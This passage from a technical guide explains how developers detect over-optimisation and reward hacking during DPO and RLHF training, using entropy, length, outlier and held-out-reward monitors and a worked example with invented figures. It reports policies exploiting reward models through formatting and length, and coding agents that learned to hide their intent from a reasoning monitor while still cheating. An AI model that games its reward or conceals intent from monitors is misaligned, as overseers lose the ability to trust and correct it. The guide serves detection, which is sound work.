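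In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy and win probability rose together at first, and later they often began to fall at the same time. In some of the 35-billion-parameter runs on the private dataset, entropy fell sharply after 500 steps, and win probability fell with it. Variety across prompts, measured by counting distinct word sequences, kept growing during the decline, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the problem.

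With the hinge loss, by contrast, entropy kept rising but the total probability of the top ten tokens shrank, so the policy became more likely to pick an odd token, such as a word in another language. If the top ten hold 99% of the probability, a 300-token response sampled without restrictions contains about 3 tokens from outside them, and at 95% about 15. That total did not fall in the DPO and IPO runs, so it is a poor signal for those methods when used alone.

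The evidence is learning curves from two models, with a reward model as the judge. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold, but they give no threshold that works across models. They also warn against forcing entropy to stay in a fixed range, because a request for a random number needs a wide spread of tokens.

A fall in entropy can also be harmless, as when a policy becomes more certain of a correct answer. Falling entropy is an especially doubtful signal in RLHF. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF produced much less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning but generalised better to new kinds of prompt.

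### Length and unfinished responses

To see how far a policy relies on length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses at each checkpoint and fitted

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = γ · |y| + error,

where |y| is the response's length. The R² of this regression shows how much of the implicit reward length explains.

A high R² does not prove that the policy is exploiting length. The log-ratio on the left-hand side, averaged over the policy's own samples, is the KL divergence, which adds up over tokens. If the policy differs from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token, the expected log-ratio is 5 for a 100-token response and 20 for a 400-token one, even if the policy has no bias towards long responses. Since R² was highest at small KL budgets, a stopping rule based on it would also tend to stop too early. The regression is more useful for deciding whether the win rate needs a length correction.

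A simpler measure is the share of responses that stop mid-sentence. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, on increasing amounts of synthetic preference data. They measured win rates on 2,048 test prompts against the dataset's preferred responses, with gpt-oss-20b as the judge.

Whenever the win rate changed by more than one point, the share of unfinished responses moved in the opposite direction. With the largest amount of data, Olmo 3 7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and its share of unfinished responses rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. On summaries, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate declined steadily as its share of unfinished responses rose from 1.6% to 8.1%.

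These figures come from separate runs with different amounts of data, so they are only indirect evidence about checkpoints within a run. The measure can also miss a decline, because it sometimes changes very little. It gives false alarms when the training texts lack a final full stop, as many human-written TL;DR summaries do. Banerjee and colleagues recommend running a full evaluation after a sharp rise, and warn that a flat rate doesn't show that further training is safe.

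### Signals from the reward model

RLHF runs normally log the proxy reward and the KL divergence, but neither shows whether the policy is improving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a harmful change, such as a sycophantic tone, may add very little to the divergence.

The survey describes several monitors that look for exploitation more directly. Evaluator Stress Tests alter the policy's responses and measure how the reward model's scores change. If adding bullet points raises the score by 0.5 while deleting an essential fact lowers it by only 0.1, recent gains in reward may come from formatting. Another monitor tracks the total magnitude of the activations in the policy's final layer. In the work the survey cites, this magnitude dropped sharply as the policy began to ignore the user's input and repeat high-scoring templates. This monitor needs no extra model, so running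 it throughout training takes little compute.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses inside the reward model. They train it to compress each response into a short vector z that keeps mainly the information relevant to preferences. They then compute how far z lies from the vectors of the starting model's responses:

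D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the mean of those vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. This squared Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much each feature normally varies. If the vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each response. The method counts a response as an outlier if its p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01.

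The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of responses that are outliers. At the threshold used, it should be about 1% at the start of training, and a rise is a warning sign that the policy is exploiting the reward model. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers.

A policy that learns a useful new format could also trigger a warning, because unusual responses aren't necessarily bad. The method also requires this kind of reward model. Miao and colleagues separately propose penalising the same distance during training. A developer who did this could no longer treat the outlier share as an independent check, because the policy would be learning to keep it low.

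The survey gives an example of the same risk with a different monitor. Coding agents trained against a monitor that read their reasoning learned to hide their intent from it while continuing to cheat.

### A held-out reward

A more general check for RLHF is to score the policy's responses with a second reward model that is not used in training. The two models' scores may be on different scales, so the developer should standardise each model's scores against those it gives the starting model's responses. If the held-out reward falls while the training reward rises, that is a warning sign of over-optimisation.

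*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an example with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. In a run on medical questions, the training score and a gold score on a different set of questions rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points, but 29 points is already large, so the direction of the gold score is more informative than the size of the gap. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

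Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, turn the comparison into two numbers. One is the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over a moving window of recent responses. The other is the "regret gap",

(rise in training reward) − α · (rise in true reward),

where the first tenth of the run sets the conversion factor α. They trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, and with no reward for correct answers. By the end, the correlation was −0.02 and the regret gap was 1.10.

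The policy's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The responses had grown to the 256-token limit, which cut off the answer at the end.

The average true reward fell only slightly during this collapse, from 0.10 to about 0.03 by these figures, because a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. The correlation stayed near zero for the whole run, so it could not be used to tell when the collapse began. Counting usable answers would have been a better way to monitor the run.

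A held-out reward model can miss a decline if it shares the training model's errors, as the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did. It can also falsely indicate a decline if it gives lower scores to a harmless change in style.

### Reward accuracy on fresh pairs

A reward's accuracy on the original dataset is weak evidence of how well it ranks the responses that the policy now writes. To measure this, a developer can sample two responses to each held-out prompt from the current policy, ask a person or a model judge which is better, and count how often the reward agrees. The method works for explicit and implicit rewards. The warning sign is accuracy that stays steady on the dataset but falls towards 50%, the level of chance, on the new pairs. In RLHF, the policy is then training on scores that no longer separate its better responses from its worse ones.

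The evidence for this check is indirect. Lin and colleagues found that implicit rewards lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues found in their experiments that reward models that were inaccurate on the policy's own responses tended to cause over-optimisation. Neither study tested accuracy on fresh pairs as a stopping rule.

Accuracy can also fall because the policy's responses have become more alike. Suppose a reward agrees with the judge on 75% of clear pairs and 50% of near-ties. If near-ties rise from 20% to 60% of the pairs, overall accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, even though the reward is as good as before. Judging each pair in both orders and dropping those where the verdict changes removes many near-ties.

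### Win rate against KL divergence

The most expensive check is also the most direct. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by a measure other than the loss, such as the win rate, and Barla and colleagues also warn against using validation loss for early stopping. The procedure is:

1. Save checkpoints often, especially early in the run.
2. At each one, generate responses to the same held-out prompts and have a judge compare them with a fixed opponent's, in both orders.
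3. Estimate the KL divergence from the same responses.
4. Plot the win rate against the divergence, and compute the rank correlation between falling loss and win rate.

It is important to evaluate early checkpoints because win rate can peak well before the end of an epoch. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO on TL;DR clearly lost to its starting version in the second epoch. A developer who evaluated only then might have concluded that DPO doesn't work on this dataset.

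A developer can estimate the peak in win rate by fitting the scaling curve d(a − b·log d) to the gain in win rate, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Dividing the gain by d gives a − b·log d, which is linear in log d, so ordinary linear regression can estimate a and b.

The fit is misleading if the data have no peak, because the formula gives one whenever b is positive, even if it lies far beyond the last checkpoint. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward need not produce a peak. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant has the wrong values but ranks every response correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper cites an analysis in which quality could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

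For direct methods, a weak correlation between loss and win rate is normal. When Mahadik and colleagues pooled their DPO runs across five model sizes, lower validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.18 with better chat results and 0.10 with better results on fixed tests.

Short runs can reduce the compute needed to compare settings. About 30% of the way through training, the ranking of settings by overall benchmark score correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that scored best at that point also finished best, whereas the best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model finished worst of the nine tested. A setting that over-optimises quickly could still lead at 30% and fall behind later, so developers should evaluate the finalists again.

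A very small model is a poor substitute for a larger one in this work. When two judges ranked the settings, their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.90 for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but −0.27 at 0.6 billion.

### An invented run

Suppose a developer trains a model with DPO, saves five checkpoints, and measures win rates over the starting model on 500 prompts for each trained checkpoint. All the numbers are invented:

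| Checkpoint | Validation loss | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Gain divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 0.62 | 4 | 58% | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 11 | 61% | 3.32 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 25 | 57% | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 48 | 52% | 0.29 |

The loss improves at every checkpoint, so choosing by loss would select checkpoint 5, which has a win rate 9 points below the best. Ranked from highest loss to lowest, the checkpoints are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Their ranks by win rate are 1, 4, 5, 3, 2. The squared differences sum to 18, so the rank correlation is

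1 − 6 · 18 / (5 · 24) = 0.1.

With five checkpoints, even a correlation of 0.9 would miss the usual 5% significance threshold, so this number is weak evidence. It also doesn't show that the win rate rises each time the loss falls up to checkpoint 3, then drops each time the loss falls after that.

Regressing the last column on log d gives a ≈ 6.5 and b ≈ 3.1. The fitted peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) ≈ 3.0, or a KL divergence of about 9 nats, with a win rate of about 59%. This location is only approximate, since fitting a quadratic in d instead puts the peak near 13 nats. The peak of the original curve would also move to about 17 nats if the win rates of checkpoints 2 and 3 were 2 points lower and those of 4 and 5 were 2 points higher, and each of these changes is smaller than one standard error.

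The fall from 61% to 57% is within noise. If the checkpoints use separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, so this fall is only 1.3 standard errors. The fall from 61% to 52% is 2.9 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance even after allowing for the choice of checkpoint 3 as the best of four. This larger fall also makes it more likely that the drop to 57% was real.

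At checkpoint 4, the developer would not yet have had good reason to stop and could reasonably have continued training while saving checkpoints. Detecting a true fall of 4 points in win rate 80% of the time takes about 2,400 separate prompts per checkpoint, or fewer if both checkpoints use the same prompts. If entropy had started to fall or the number of unfinished responses had jumped, the developer would have had a reason to run that larger evaluation at that point.

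The evidence at checkpoint 5 supports ending the run and discarding that checkpoint. Checkpoint 3 is the natural choice, but its 61% win rate is probably a slight overestimate because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. Checkpoint 2 is statistically tied with it and is closer to the starting model, so it may be the better choice if the model's other skills matter. Comparing the two directly on new prompts would help decide between them.

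The decline could also come from the judge, for example if it penalises a style that people don't mind. Before attributing the decline to over-optimisation, the developer should have people compare responses from checkpoints 3 and 5. If they also prefer checkpoint 3, the next run should use a higher beta or save more checkpoints between 4 and 25 nats.
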